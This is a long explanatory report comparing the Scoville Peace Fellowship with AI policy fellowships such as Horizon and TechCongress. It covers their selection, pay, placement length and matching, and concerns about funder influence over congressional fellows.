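# The Scoville Peace Fellowship as a Model for AI Policy Fellowships

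## How the Scoville Fellowship works and why AI programs refer to it

The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship, which started in 1987, pays recent graduates to work for six to nine months at think tanks and advocacy groups in Washington, DC, on nuclear weapons and other international security issues. It comes up in discussions of AI policy because Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, cited it in 2021 while setting up a Washington fellowship for people interested in AI and biosecurity. That program was the forerunner of the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in technology policy jobs in Washington.

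All of these are placement fellowships, which select people, pay them and place them full time at a host organization that directs their daily work. In a research fellowship, fellows instead carry out a supervised project of their own, usually for about three months, and never join a host's staff. To avoid becoming a research fellowship, Scoville has every host sign an agreement that rules out using the post as office space for unrelated independent research.

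The program is small, so any effect it has had on arms control has come through a couple of hundred people. The Scoville Fellowship's *Our Mission* lists 234 fellowships awarded in the first 39 years, or six a year. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Scoville Effect* (2016) put the number of alumni at 165, so the pace has changed little, at about seven a year over the past decade.

### Who Scoville was

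Herbert "Pete" Scoville (1915–1985) was a physical chemist who spent most of his career in government. The Scoville Fellowship's *Herbert Scoville, Jr* describes that career and his later activism. In 1954, while at the Department of Defense, he argued for a nuclear test ban treaty with the Soviet Union. At the Central Intelligence Agency, from 1955 to 1963, he helped develop the technology that lets one country check for itself whether another is complying with an arms treaty. He then spent six years at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he developed positions on the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After leaving in 1969, he campaigned against the MX missile and the "Star Wars" missile defense program, among other things, and helped found the Arms Control Association, which still hosts Scoville fellows.

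The fellowship takes its purpose from two of Scoville's habits, touring campuses and giving junior people a real part in the work. His daughter Molly Scoville Fitzmaurice, who sits on the fellowship's board, told the Carnegie Corporation of New York that no student group was too small or too far away for him, and that he wanted to turn campus activists into Washington's next experts. She also said that when his young assistant at the CIA, Thomas Halsted, sat at the edge of the room during a briefing for the agency's leadership, Scoville called him over to the table and asked for his views. This is a family story in an article by one of the program's funders, but the program does ask hosts to treat fellows in much the same way, under rules described below.

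### One applicant, from form to last day

The Scoville Fellowship set a February 27 deadline for applications to its fall 2026 term. According to its *Application Information*, applicants submit a two-page CV, transcripts from every college attended, two letters of reference, and two essays of at most 750 words. One essay is about the applicant. The other must identify the greatest emerging threat to international peace and security, explain the choice, and propose a solution. Applicants also name five or six hosts they would like to work for. Letters may not come from board members, current funders or anyone on a host's staff, which keeps the most obvious insiders from recommending their own candidates.

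The board of directors reads the applications and looks for good grades and good writing. It also gives weight to a record of activism or advocacy, such as organizing a campus forum, joining a local group or publishing opinion pieces. The board prefers advocacy on peace and security but doesn't require it. It also favors applicants without substantial public-interest or government experience in Washington, though a think tank hiring for the same position would probably count that experience in a candidate's favor. The board does this because one of the fellowship's stated goals is to reach people who might otherwise never get the chance to do this work in the capital.

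Around 2022 and 2023, the Scoville Fellowship drew more than 100 applications per cycle. The board interviewed up to eight or nine people, and at most four or five became fellows. The long-run average is closer to three fellows per cycle, which would put the acceptance rate below 3%. Most applicants are rejected on their written applications, and those who reach the interview have roughly an even chance. The fellowship's *Selection Criteria* still describes the program as "extremely competitive" but gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell whether the odds have changed since.

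According to the Scoville Fellowship's *2026 Finalists*, each finalist for fall 2026 had to arrange 20- to 30-minute conversations with five or six hosts before the board's Zoom interviews on June 12. The program coaches finalists to find out who would supervise them, whether junior staff publish under their own names, whether a funding cut might end the project they have in mind, and who answers the phones. Hosts meet the candidates before the board makes its selection, but these conversations don't affect its decision.

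After the board has made its decision, selected fellows and host organizations choose each other in a step called matching. Each fellow first picks from a list of about 25 participating organizations, with advice from board members, staff and former fellows. If two fellows want the same host, the host takes the one it judges the better fit, and the other chooses another organization from the list. The Scoville Fellowship's *Participating Organizations* warns applicants that they may not get their first or second choice. Fellows who get neither still keep the fellowship and are placed with another host.

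Work for the fall term starts between July 15 and October 1. According to the Scoville Fellowship's *What Fellows Do*, the fellow and the supervisor write a contract listing the fellow's projects and what each should produce. The fellow, the supervisor and the host's director also sign the program's standard agreement. Under a version from around 2021, the fellow must report to senior staff and do "substantive, challenging policy work". The supervisor must review the fellow's performance after about two months, early enough for the fellow to act on the feedback. The fellow gets the same desk and equipment as other junior staff and attends staff meetings. Fellows may not lobby. They also may not write grant proposals for the host, which a small nonprofit might otherwise ask of a capable writer it doesn't have to pay.

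The fellow must also work forty hours a week, send a report to the program's executive director on the 15th of every month, and attend the program's meetings with policy experts and alumni, which should take up no more than about a tenth of the month. Within the first month, the fellow picks two mentors, a former fellow and a board member, who both get copies of the monthly reports. A fellow in a bad placement therefore has at least three people outside the host organization to tell about it.

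The program pays a fellow's salary for at most nine months and does not extend it, so a fellow who wants to stay has to persuade the host to hire them. The fellow and supervisor each write an evaluation within 60 days, and a host that does not submit its evaluation cannot have another fellow until it does.

### Why hosts want fellows and why they have to wait for them

The host benefits from the arrangement. It provides a desk and a supervisor's time and covers the cost of getting to meetings. In return, it gets up to nine months of full-time work from a fellow whom the program selects from about a hundred applicants and pays. A fellow can take on a project that the host would not have had the staff to start. Fellows also help with the host's main work. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) page *Elena Tiedens* lists the think tank's fall 2025 fellow as one of eight co-authors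 on a December 2025 report about managing escalation in Indo-Pacific conflicts. In spring 2026, Simon Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), was contributing to its 2026 index of nuclear security.

Hosts speak well of the program, as one would expect from people who receive free staff. Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear program, for example, told the Carnegie Corporation of New York that it was among the preeminent training programs for security experts. A stronger sign that hosts value the program is that it needs a rule to stop the same hosts from taking fellows term after term.

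A host organization that has just had a fellow must wait before it can have another. For the spring 2025 term, the Scoville Fellowship's *Participating Organizations* set the wait at two semesters and listed seven organizations as ineligible, more than a quarter of those on its list. By fall 2026, the wait was "one or two semesters", and only three hosts were ineligible. The program seems to apply this looser rule case by case. Its *Meet our Fellows* shows three hosts with fall 2025 fellows, and only one of them, the Friends Committee on National Legislation Education Fund, is ineligible for fall 2026.

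The two-semester wait matters because fellows choose their hosts, and their choices are not evenly spread. If they were, six or seven fellows a year across about 25 hosts would give each host a fellow roughly every four years, and the wait would never matter. Win Without War Education Fund, an advocacy group, had a fellow in fall 2024 and its next in spring 2026, the earliest term the rule allowed. Without a limit like this, a few popular hosts could take a large share of the fellows, and less popular hosts would spend time interviewing fellows who never came. The drawback for fellows is that the best host for their subject may be closed that term.

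### How much AI there is in Scoville

Fellows may work only on the program's approved issues. AI falls under "Emerging Technology Threats", which covers drones, artificial intelligence, cyber warfare, satellites and space "in a security context". The other issues are nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, climate and security, peacebuilding, and global health security, which includes biosecurity. A fellow could therefore work on military AI or on how AI changes nuclear risk, but not, for example, on AI and employment.

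Ishan Sharma is the clearest case of an AI placement. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Introduces Fall 2020 Scoville Fellow* describes a portfolio of artificial intelligence, surveillance, internet governance and the cyber strategies of China and the United States. Sharma had just won an essay contest with a proposal for how democracies might govern AI surveillance instead of banning it, and later told the Scoville Fellowship that the program's professional development money had paid for a trip to the World AI Summit in Amsterdam. Sylvia Mishra, a 2018 fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, credits the fellowship with a start in studying how emerging technologies affect nuclear deterrence.

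Such placements look like exceptions. Of the spring 2025 fellows, Celia McDowall joined the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear program and Lipi Shetty went to the Arms Control Association to work on disarmament. The Scoville Fellowship's *Articles by Scoville Fellows in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* lists dozens of pieces, some written decades after the fellowship, and none has AI in its title. The list overstates how rare AI work is among fellows, because the *Bulletin* focuses on nuclear weapons and its contributors tend to write about them. Still, Scoville has supplied very few AI specialists, so if it is useful to AI policy, it is mainly as an example of how to run a program.

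### What Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021

Only a few lines document the link between Scoville and AI fellowships. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a fellowship on "high-priority emerging technologies, especially AI and biotechnology", with placements in executive branch offices, Congress and think tanks. A footnote listed three "partly analogous" programs that had been successful: the Science and Technology Policy Fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which puts scientists into federal agencies and Congress; TechCongress, which puts technologists into congressional offices; and Scoville.

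When Open Philanthropy announced the program, it also listed comparable programs by track. It listed AAAS for the executive branch and congressional tracks, TechCongress for the congressional track, and Scoville only for the junior fellowships at think tanks. No other program on its list represented the entry level.

Open Philanthropy's junior fellows were to be people who had recently finished a bachelor's or master's degree. They would spend six months at a Washington think tank, helping with research, writing short pieces and organizing events, which is close to what Scoville fellows do. Open Philanthropy gave the Brookings Institution as an example of where its fellows might go, and Brookings also takes Scoville fellows.

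The 2021 call gives little reason to think that Open Philanthropy copied Scoville, which it describes only as partly analogous. The footnote is attached to a general statement that fellowships are a great way for people to gain experience of policy work, and it doesn't credit any particular rule to Scoville. To support its expectation that nearly all finalists would find a host, Open Philanthropy used figures from the other two programs: seven placement offers for each TechCongress fellow in 2020, and 100 offices interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019.

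The designs also differ where Scoville is most distinctive. Open Philanthropy's think tank finalists first completed eight weeks of part-time training, at around seven hours a week plus a weekend in Washington. Scoville has no such course. After the training, finalists had two months to find a host that would accept them, with plenty of coaching and introductions. They became "fellows" only if they found one, and otherwise left the program. At Scoville, the host must accept the board's decision unless two fellows want the same placement. Open Philanthropy's junior fellowships could also last up to twelve months if all sides agreed, while Scoville's last nine at most.

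Both programs offer recent graduates a short paid post at a think tank, but such posts are common enough in Washington that Open Philanthropy could have arrived at the idea without Scoville. So the 2021 documents support the modest claim that the people planning an AI fellowship knew of Scoville, thought it had worked, and saw it as the closest existing match for one of their four categories of fellow. For the other three, they looked to programs that take people with more experience.

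## Choosing fellows, hosts, pay and length

Horizon and TechCongress take some people near the start of their careers, as Scoville does, but they also take people with a decade or more of experience and pay them far more. Anyone designing a fellowship has to decide early which career stage to recruit from, because that largely determines which hosts will accept the fellows and how many fellows the budget will cover.

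Travis Moore told Bannan, in *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*, that he started TechCongress in 2015 because he had needed a program like it as a congressional staffer. More than 200 people applied for the first class within three weeks, according to New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016). The program chose two: a privacy specialist who had spent 16 years at Microsoft and an analyst of Chinese defense. Khan (2026), in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, counts nearly 140 fellows since then, or about 13 a year, twice Scoville's pace. TechCongress wanted 20 fellows for 2026, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* (2025), but only 16 arrived that January (TechCongress, 2026).

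The table gives each program's latest terms. Horizon's come from the call for its 2027 cohort, which Binghamton University reposted in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. TechCongress' come from its *Application & Fellowship Resources* and a job advertisement that TechCongress (2026) published in May. Scoville's salary comes from its *Scoville Peace and Security Fellowship*.

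| | Scoville (fall 2026) | Horizon (2027) | TechCongress (2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career stage | Recent graduates with at least a bachelor's degree | Junior fellow: typically under 3 years' work and no PhD. Fellow: 3+ years or a PhD. Senior fellow: 12+ years | Early career: 2–6 years, counting graduate study. Senior: 8+ years |
| Evidence | Two essays, transcripts, two reference letters, interview | Written questions, interviews, reference checks, short paid work test | Two essays, policy memo, anonymized résumé, two interviews, reference checks |
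| Training before placement | None | Ten weeks, part-time and remote, with a weekend in Washington | Three weeks in Washington |
| Hosts | About 25 nonprofits | Junior fellows: think tanks. Others: agencies, Congress or think tanks | Congressional offices and committees |
| Length | 6–9 months | Junior fellows: 6 months. Others: 12 months, with a possible second term | Early career: 10 months. Senior: 12 months |
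| Salary, annual rate | $51,396 | $78,000, $130,000 or $190,000+ | $78,000 or $100,600 |
| Other support | Part of health insurance, $1,200 for professional development, travel to Washington | $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development, up to $3,000 for relocation | Up to $425 a month for health insurance, up to $2,000 each for moving, first-month housing and travel, $500 for work clothes |
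| Work status | Citizens preferred; noncitizens must live in the US and have a work visa | Anyone eligible to work in the US | US citizens, and immigrants eligible for DACA |

### Career stage and evidence

A new graduate with a bachelor's degree and no work experience can apply to Scoville, or to Horizon as a junior fellow, but not to TechCongress, which requires work experience and doesn't count internships. Horizon also accepts students who will graduate by summer 2027. Its junior fellows can go only to think tanks, initially for six months, which makes the junior track the closest counterpart to Scoville.

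The two programs would still pick different people. Horizon wants applicants who know something about AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology, and it accepts coursework, research, policy writing or "deep self-study" as evidence. Scoville looks for an interest in peace and security, and prefers applicants with some experience of activism. A computer science graduate who had never organized anything would be a reasonable candidate for Horizon but a weak one for Scoville.

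A record of activism could even hurt applicants for some of the jobs that Horizon and TechCongress fill. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, says in its guide *AI policy in the US government* that many AI policy jobs in government are partisan, and it counts past donations among an applicant's ties to a party. TechCongress places equal numbers of fellows with Democrats and Republicans, so it needs people whom offices on either side will accept.

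TechCongress has also broadened its definition of a technologist. Khan, who manages its outreach, writes that in the early years it looked for degrees or experience in science and engineering. It has since taken journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists, and Khan says congressional offices were eager to have them. For 2027 it is recruiting one or two people who specialize in climate and energy, government innovation, or science policy. This breadth probably makes the cohort more useful, but a funder who cares only about AI can't assume that every fellow will work on it.

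All three programs rely on written answers, and AI has made it harder to tell what those answers show about an applicant. TechCongress allows applicants to use AI and only reminds them that everyone else has the same models. Khan says it is noticeable when people have AI answer the personal questions or write large parts of their essays, but staff have no way to count the cases they miss. The problem is worst for Scoville, which rejects most applicants before any interview, although it can compare the essays with transcripts and letters. Horizon's paid work test is closer to the job, but if applicants take it at home, they can use AI there too. Interviews are harder to fake but take much more staff time.

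Scoville asks referees to comment in their letters on an applicant's maturity and judgment. This is useful for a board choosing 23-year-olds, but it favors students whose professors know them well. TechCongress asks only for the names of two references and contacts them shortly before making offers. Its first-round reviewers read applications without names or photographs. Scoville could not easily do the same while it requires sealed transcripts and personal letters.

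### Training and matching

Horizon's 2027 cycle takes about a year from application to first day. Applications closed on August 30, 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. From January to March, new fellows train remotely while keeping their jobs or finishing their degrees. They learn how the federal government works and practice writing memos and analyzing policy. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on emerging technology.

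Matching follows in April and May. Fellows decide which hosts to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them practice for interviews. Most get more than one offer, and Horizon reports a matching rate of nearly 100%. Placements and salaries generally begin in the summer, so fellows have to support themselves through training and matching, which is harder for those without a job.

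A year is a long time in AI policy. Horizon seems to recognize this, since it also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible, though newcomers have no equivalent.

TechCongress trains people during the fellowship. Fellows spend the first three weeks in Washington learning congressional procedure, memo writing and how to plan a hearing. In 2026, two former fellows took the new fellows through bills they had worked on about algorithmic accountability and data privacy. Horizon fellows joined them for a tour of Capitol Hill and an event where they met congressional staff. After the training, fellows have three weeks to find a congressional office to work in, and TechCongress says every fellow so far has found one.

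Scoville relies on the host's supervisor to teach the fellow. That is reasonable at a think tank, where the supervisor reads every draft a research assistant writes. It would be riskier in a congressional office, where a new adviser may have to brief a member on the first bill that comes up.

### What newcomers learn and affect at different hosts

At a think tank or advocacy group, a newcomer mostly learns one subject and how to write about it for busy people. Open Philanthropy expected its junior fellows to spend some of their time on project and communications support, as ordinary junior staff do. The Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, lists administrative and event skills alongside research in its *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Technology and National Security Program*. The drawback of these jobs is that they are removed from policy decisions. Wellesley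 College's *Introduction to Think Tanks* warns students that the work can feel less tangible because they aren't writing policy themselves. Scoville fellows are further from those decisions than most, since they can't lobby Congress for what they recommend. They can still publish reports, which they can show to their next employer.

In Congress, fellows work much like ordinary staff and report to someone senior, such as a legislative director. Duties in TechCongress' *Congressional Innovation Fellowship* include writing legislation and preparing hearings. Many fellows also read bills, follow the news, meet interest groups and advise colleagues, and some have helped write oversight letters. The work is broad, so someone who came to work on AI may spend weeks on other things. Open Philanthropy wanted congressional fellows who would be happy with that. A fellow can add language to a bill, but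 TechCongress admits that fellows rarely pass one during a fellowship, and it judges them more by what they learn.

Agencies carry out the law, and they have the most obvious use for technical knowledge. In 2024 TechCongress announced a one-time AI Safety Fellowship, its first program in the executive branch, to show agencies why they should hire people with this knowledge permanently. TechCongress' *ai security fellowship*, which uses the program's later name, lists possible tasks, such as testing models for dangerous behavior, preparing threat assessments and advising agencies' chief AI officers. A fellow who does this well can shape the guidelines that companies and other agencies follow. But agency work depends heavily on who is president. These fellows were supposed to help carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than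 halfway through the fellowship year.

Agencies also ask for the most experience. The 2024 fellowship required at least seven years of work or postgraduate study. Open Philanthropy wanted several years of professional experience for both agencies and Congress, and strongly preferred a graduate degree for agencies. For Congress, at least, the experience requirement is partly the programs' choice. TechCongress places people with two years' experience, and congressional offices hire many staff straight out of college. Those hires usually answer phones and letters before they move into advising.

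According to 80,000 Hours, most federal jobs require US citizenship, but many think tanks take noncitizens. Open Philanthropy noted in 2021 that permanent residents could work in most congressional offices. TechCongress, however, accepts only citizens and people eligible for DACA, which protects some immigrants who came to the country as children. A permanent resident could therefore work in Congress through Horizon but not through TechCongress.

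Security clearances matter mainly in the executive branch, especially in national security agencies. TechCongress fellows don't need a clearance, though committees that handle classified material may be reluctant to host fellows without one. The 2024 agency fellows had to pass a federal background check. Young people can still be eligible for classified work. IDA's *Who Should Apply* describes a science policy fellowship for citizens with recent bachelor's or master's degrees who are willing to undergo a security investigation.

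So a think tank is usually the realistic way into policy work for a newcomer without a graduate degree. That is a good reason for an AI program to have a Scoville-like track, but such a track won't quickly put technical people in the government offices that make decisions.

### How long a placement should last

TechCongress's early-career term runs from January to October, but orientation and matching take the first six weeks. That leaves about eight and a half months in an office, slightly less than a full Scoville term. Early-career fellows can take an extra two weeks of pay at the end, and senior fellows an extra month, partly so they can look for a job. Even senior fellows serve for only half of a two-year Congress.

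Six months is short for almost any policy job. A junior fellow who arrives in July has to start looking for work by about October, when a supervisor has only just learned what the fellow can do. But a short first term limits the time and money lost to a bad match. Open Philanthropy made the second six months optional, so it funded a full year only for placements that were working. Scoville's nine-month limit gives a fellow more time at the start but leaves no way to extend a placement that is going well.

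Research fellowships are shorter still and serve a different purpose. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, from a think tank on AI governance, pays $21,000 for three months in Washington. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field, choose a topic with a supervisor and produce a report, article or opinion piece. The *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), plans to take up to 45 people for three months. It pays $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows, with $3,000 more for those based in Washington or London. Others can work remotely from many countries, which a placement in a Washington office doesn't allow. The IAPS applied track, where fellows might run workshops or help assess grant applications, is closer to a placement. These programs are a cheap way to find out whether someone can do policy research, and a fellow leaves with a piece of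 writing. They mostly don't teach fellows how to be useful to a boss who has other priorities. Three months may also be too short, since more than half of the last IAPS cohort extended by 4 to 12 weeks.

### What $1 million buys

Suppose a funder has $1 million to spend on salaries alone. At Scoville's current $4,283 a month, a nine-month fellowship costs $38,547, so the money covers almost 26 fellows. The Scoville Fellowship's *Scoville Peace Fellow* gives a fall 2025 rate of $4,079 a month, at which it would have covered 27. Horizon's junior fellows earn about 50% more a month than current Scoville fellows, but a six-month term costs $39,000, so the same money covers between 25 and 26 of them. It would pay 15 early-career TechCongress fellows for ten months or nearly 10 senior ones for a year. At Horizon's middle level, $1 million pays for fewer than eight years of work, and at the senior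 level for just over five at most.

A million dollars pays for about the same number of fellows at Scoville and on Horizon's junior track only because Horizon's term is shorter. It buys about 233 months of work at Scoville and 154 from Horizon's junior fellows. Benefits widen the gap. If a junior fellow gets the full $17,000 benefits payment and the other allowances, one term costs up to $62,000, and the million covers 16 people. If Horizon halves the benefits payment for a half-year term, the million covers 18.

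The extra money mainly brings in applicants who couldn't take the job otherwise. Scoville pays only part of a fellow's health insurance, which matters less to people under 26 who can stay on a parent's plan. The program also suggests that fellows ask their lenders about deferring student loan payments, so its staff presumably know that the salary is tight for people in debt. Someone with children or no savings also has to think about moving to Washington for a job that ends within nine months. It's hard to say how many people these obstacles turn away, because most of them never apply, but losing them works against Scoville's aim of bringing in outsiders.

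Fellows face some costs before their first paycheck, and small payments can cover them. TechCongress pays up to $2,000 toward the first month's housing and $500 for professional clothes. GovAI invites applicants to ask for other arrangements if pay is a barrier. This costs less than raising everyone's stipend, but it helps only those who ask. FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* offers $5,000 for five months of part-time work, which suits only people with another income.

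The case for high salaries is strongest for experienced technologists, who have well-paid alternatives. TechCongress offered $190,000 for its AI fellowship in agencies, presumably because it doubted that AI specialists would come for less. That is nearly twice the $96,750 that its Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship pays for 2026.

Fellowships in Congress may not need to pay Horizon's rates. Someone who has just finished a five-year PhD would earn $130,000 as a Horizon fellow but $78,000 at TechCongress, which counts those five years as early-career experience. They could work in the same congressional office through either program. The American Physical Society pays $88,992 for a year in Congress and requires either a PhD or a master's degree plus three years' work, according to Illinois Physics' *Now Open*. Horizon may attract people whom the other two can't, but one Horizon fellow's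 salary would cover two early-career TechCongress terms.

Raising pay for recent graduates is much cheaper. Matching Horizon's junior rate would raise the cost of a nine-month Scoville fellowship to $58,500, so $1 million would fund 17 fellows instead of almost 26. That would be a serious loss for a large program, but Scoville takes only six or seven fellows a year. The raise would cost it $120,000 to $140,000 annually, about the salary of one mid-level Horizon fellow.

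## Paying for fellows without directing policy

In a placement fellowship, one organization pays the fellow and another directs the fellow's work. Few people would object to this at a private nonprofit, but in a congressional office, the funder may have a stake in a law that the fellow helps write.

A Scoville fellow at the Arms Control Association works for a group that openly supports arms control. Anyone who reads the fellow's articles knows who published them and can allow for the group's views. Most of what a fellow in a Senate office writes goes out under the senator's name. *Technology Policy Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's 2022 call for applications, lists "drafting legislation" and educating members of Congress about technology among the duties of congressional fellows. A reader of the resulting bill would have no way of knowing who paid for the drafting.

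### Politico's investigation of Horizon

The best-known criticism of this arrangement is Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require AI companies to have a license, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Other current and former fellows worked for two congressional committees and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

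Some of the critics Politico quoted were worried about the funders' financial interests. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers could gain, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, a rival AI company, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would protect companies like these from competition.

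Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant, not an investment, and that strict rules for the most advanced models would burden the big companies and spare their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to give any profits from Anthropic to charitable work. The companies also disagreed about licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt and an Anthropic co-founder had publicly opposed. So the evidence that Horizon fellows served the AI industry is weak.

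The critics also feared that Open Philanthropy's fellows would draw Congress away from present harms, such as biased decisions and lost privacy, because the organization cares most about catastrophes that future AI systems might cause. This worry is harder to answer, since it could come true without anyone profiting. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress might pay attention to AI only once, which would make the choice of topic very important.

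Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program doesn't pursue particular policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. He also said Horizon was now independent of Open Philanthropy, but he did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from that group.

Politico established where the fellows worked and who paid them, but did not show that anyone had told a fellow what to write. Its evidence that fellows were helping write AI bills was mostly Open Philanthropy's general job description and photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum. Some offices played down the fellows' role, including Senator Todd Young's, which said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing.

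### What Open Philanthropy looked for in 2021

Zwetsloot's answer about screening was about Horizon. The earlier program, which Open Philanthropy ran under its own name, did select partly for shared priorities. In its 2021 announcement, Open Philanthropy looked for three things besides the right seniority: "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", aptitude for policy work, and some background in technology. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral concern. Open Philanthropy explained the second and third qualities at length but did not say how much alignment was sufficient.

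Open Philanthropy soon softened the wording. Its 2022 call sought people who were interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology or had relevant experience or expertise, so a skeptic who knew the subject could qualify. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but did not expect them to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included that language.

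None of this shows how Horizon chooses fellows today, but the two programs share a history. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that he ran the first cycle independently while Open Philanthropy incubated it. Levine said that Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Even if both statements are true, the funder could still have influenced who got in through the criteria it had published.

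Another weakness of the 2022 call, which got less attention, was that a fellow could stay for a second term only if Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host all agreed. A Senate aide whose pay for next year depends on a funder with strong views has a reason to keep those views in mind, even if the funder never mentions them.

Open Philanthropy set aside $2,869,940 for the first cohort of 15 fellows, about $191,000 each including the costs of running the program. Only two fellows worked in Congress, both in the Senate. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, and three to federal agencies. Six of the ten were at Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment, CSIS and NTI, all of which also take Scoville fellows.

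### Money from AI companies

AI companies have also helped pay for fellows in Congress. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money for six AI fellows whom AAAS placed in Senate offices that October. Horizon contributed $150,000. The companies had no say in selecting or placing the fellows.

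The companies that funded the AAAS fellowship on AI could have an effect without directing policy. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, proposed the fellowship to the head of AAAS over dinner in July and then asked friends at the companies for money. AAAS rarely runs fellowships on a single issue, but Mundie, who said he was acting on his own initiative, helped persuade it to run this one just as the Senate was deciding what to do about AI. Two senators, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, had fellows from both AAAS and Horizon.

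TechCongress got its first money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 it had stopped taking corporate donations. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that he saw it as a red flag when applicants wanted to work only on AI. That makes it harder for a funder with one cause to use the program, though it probably also turns away some of the people who know most about AI.

Companies still have access to the office where a fellow works, even if the fellowship refuses corporate money. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet companies including Google and Nvidia. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. As a congressional aide,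 Moore once had to ask a big technology company to explain a bill to him, and an office without a fellow may well do the same.

Congress could avoid the problem by paying for its own experts. From 1972 until the 1990s it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which cost $22 million a year when it closed. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that a replacement would cost closer to $100 million. That is a small sum for the federal government, but Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that Congress wants to spend it.

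### Which rules apply

Politico said the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress and in federal agencies. Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) repeated this.

The claim is doubtful for congressional offices. The act provides for temporary exchanges of staff between federal agencies and outside institutions, such as universities and state governments, and the Office of Personnel Management oversees it. The House and Senate make their own rules for their members' offices, and each has an ethics committee to interpret them. A program that places fellows in both branches therefore needs advice from each agency's ethics officials and from both committees. It should ask whether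 fellows may work on a bill that could benefit their funder, and what they have to disclose.

Stretton would go further and keep fellows off any issue where their funder has specific policy interests. Applied strictly, this rule would stop a funder concerned about AI from paying for anyone to work on AI in Congress. Most programs rely on weaker protections.

### How far the safeguards go

The usual advice is to have several funders, so that no single donor can close the program by leaving. The Scoville Fellowship names five institutions and some individual donors. Horizon has more funders and much more money. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. But $11.8 million of that, or 39%, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are also the main donors behind Open Philanthropy.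 A count of funders should therefore take into account how many of them are spending the same family's money.

Horizon also refuses donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. This deals with the crudest pressure, but it doesn't screen out donors who like the people Horizon tends to choose, because they don't need to ask for anything.

Published accounts reveal some conflicts of interest. The Scoville Fellowship's *Funders and Financials* includes tax filings back to 2014, and its list of donors shows that NTI both funds the program and hosts its fellows. Disclosure works less well when money passes through an intermediary. The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon had received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy donors and need not name them with the grant. Most people who deal with a fellow won't see even a complete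 list on a website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico there should be full disclosure of where fellows come from. A program could require fellows to name their funders in their official biographies and when they meet outside groups.

Programs often point out that the host supervises the fellow. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that hosts entirely determine what fellows work on. Supervision should stop a fellow from openly pursuing a private agenda, but it works best when the supervisor knows the subject. Offices often take AI fellows because nobody there knows it. Samuel Hammond, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. A fellow in an office like that may have a lot of influence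 over what it does on AI.

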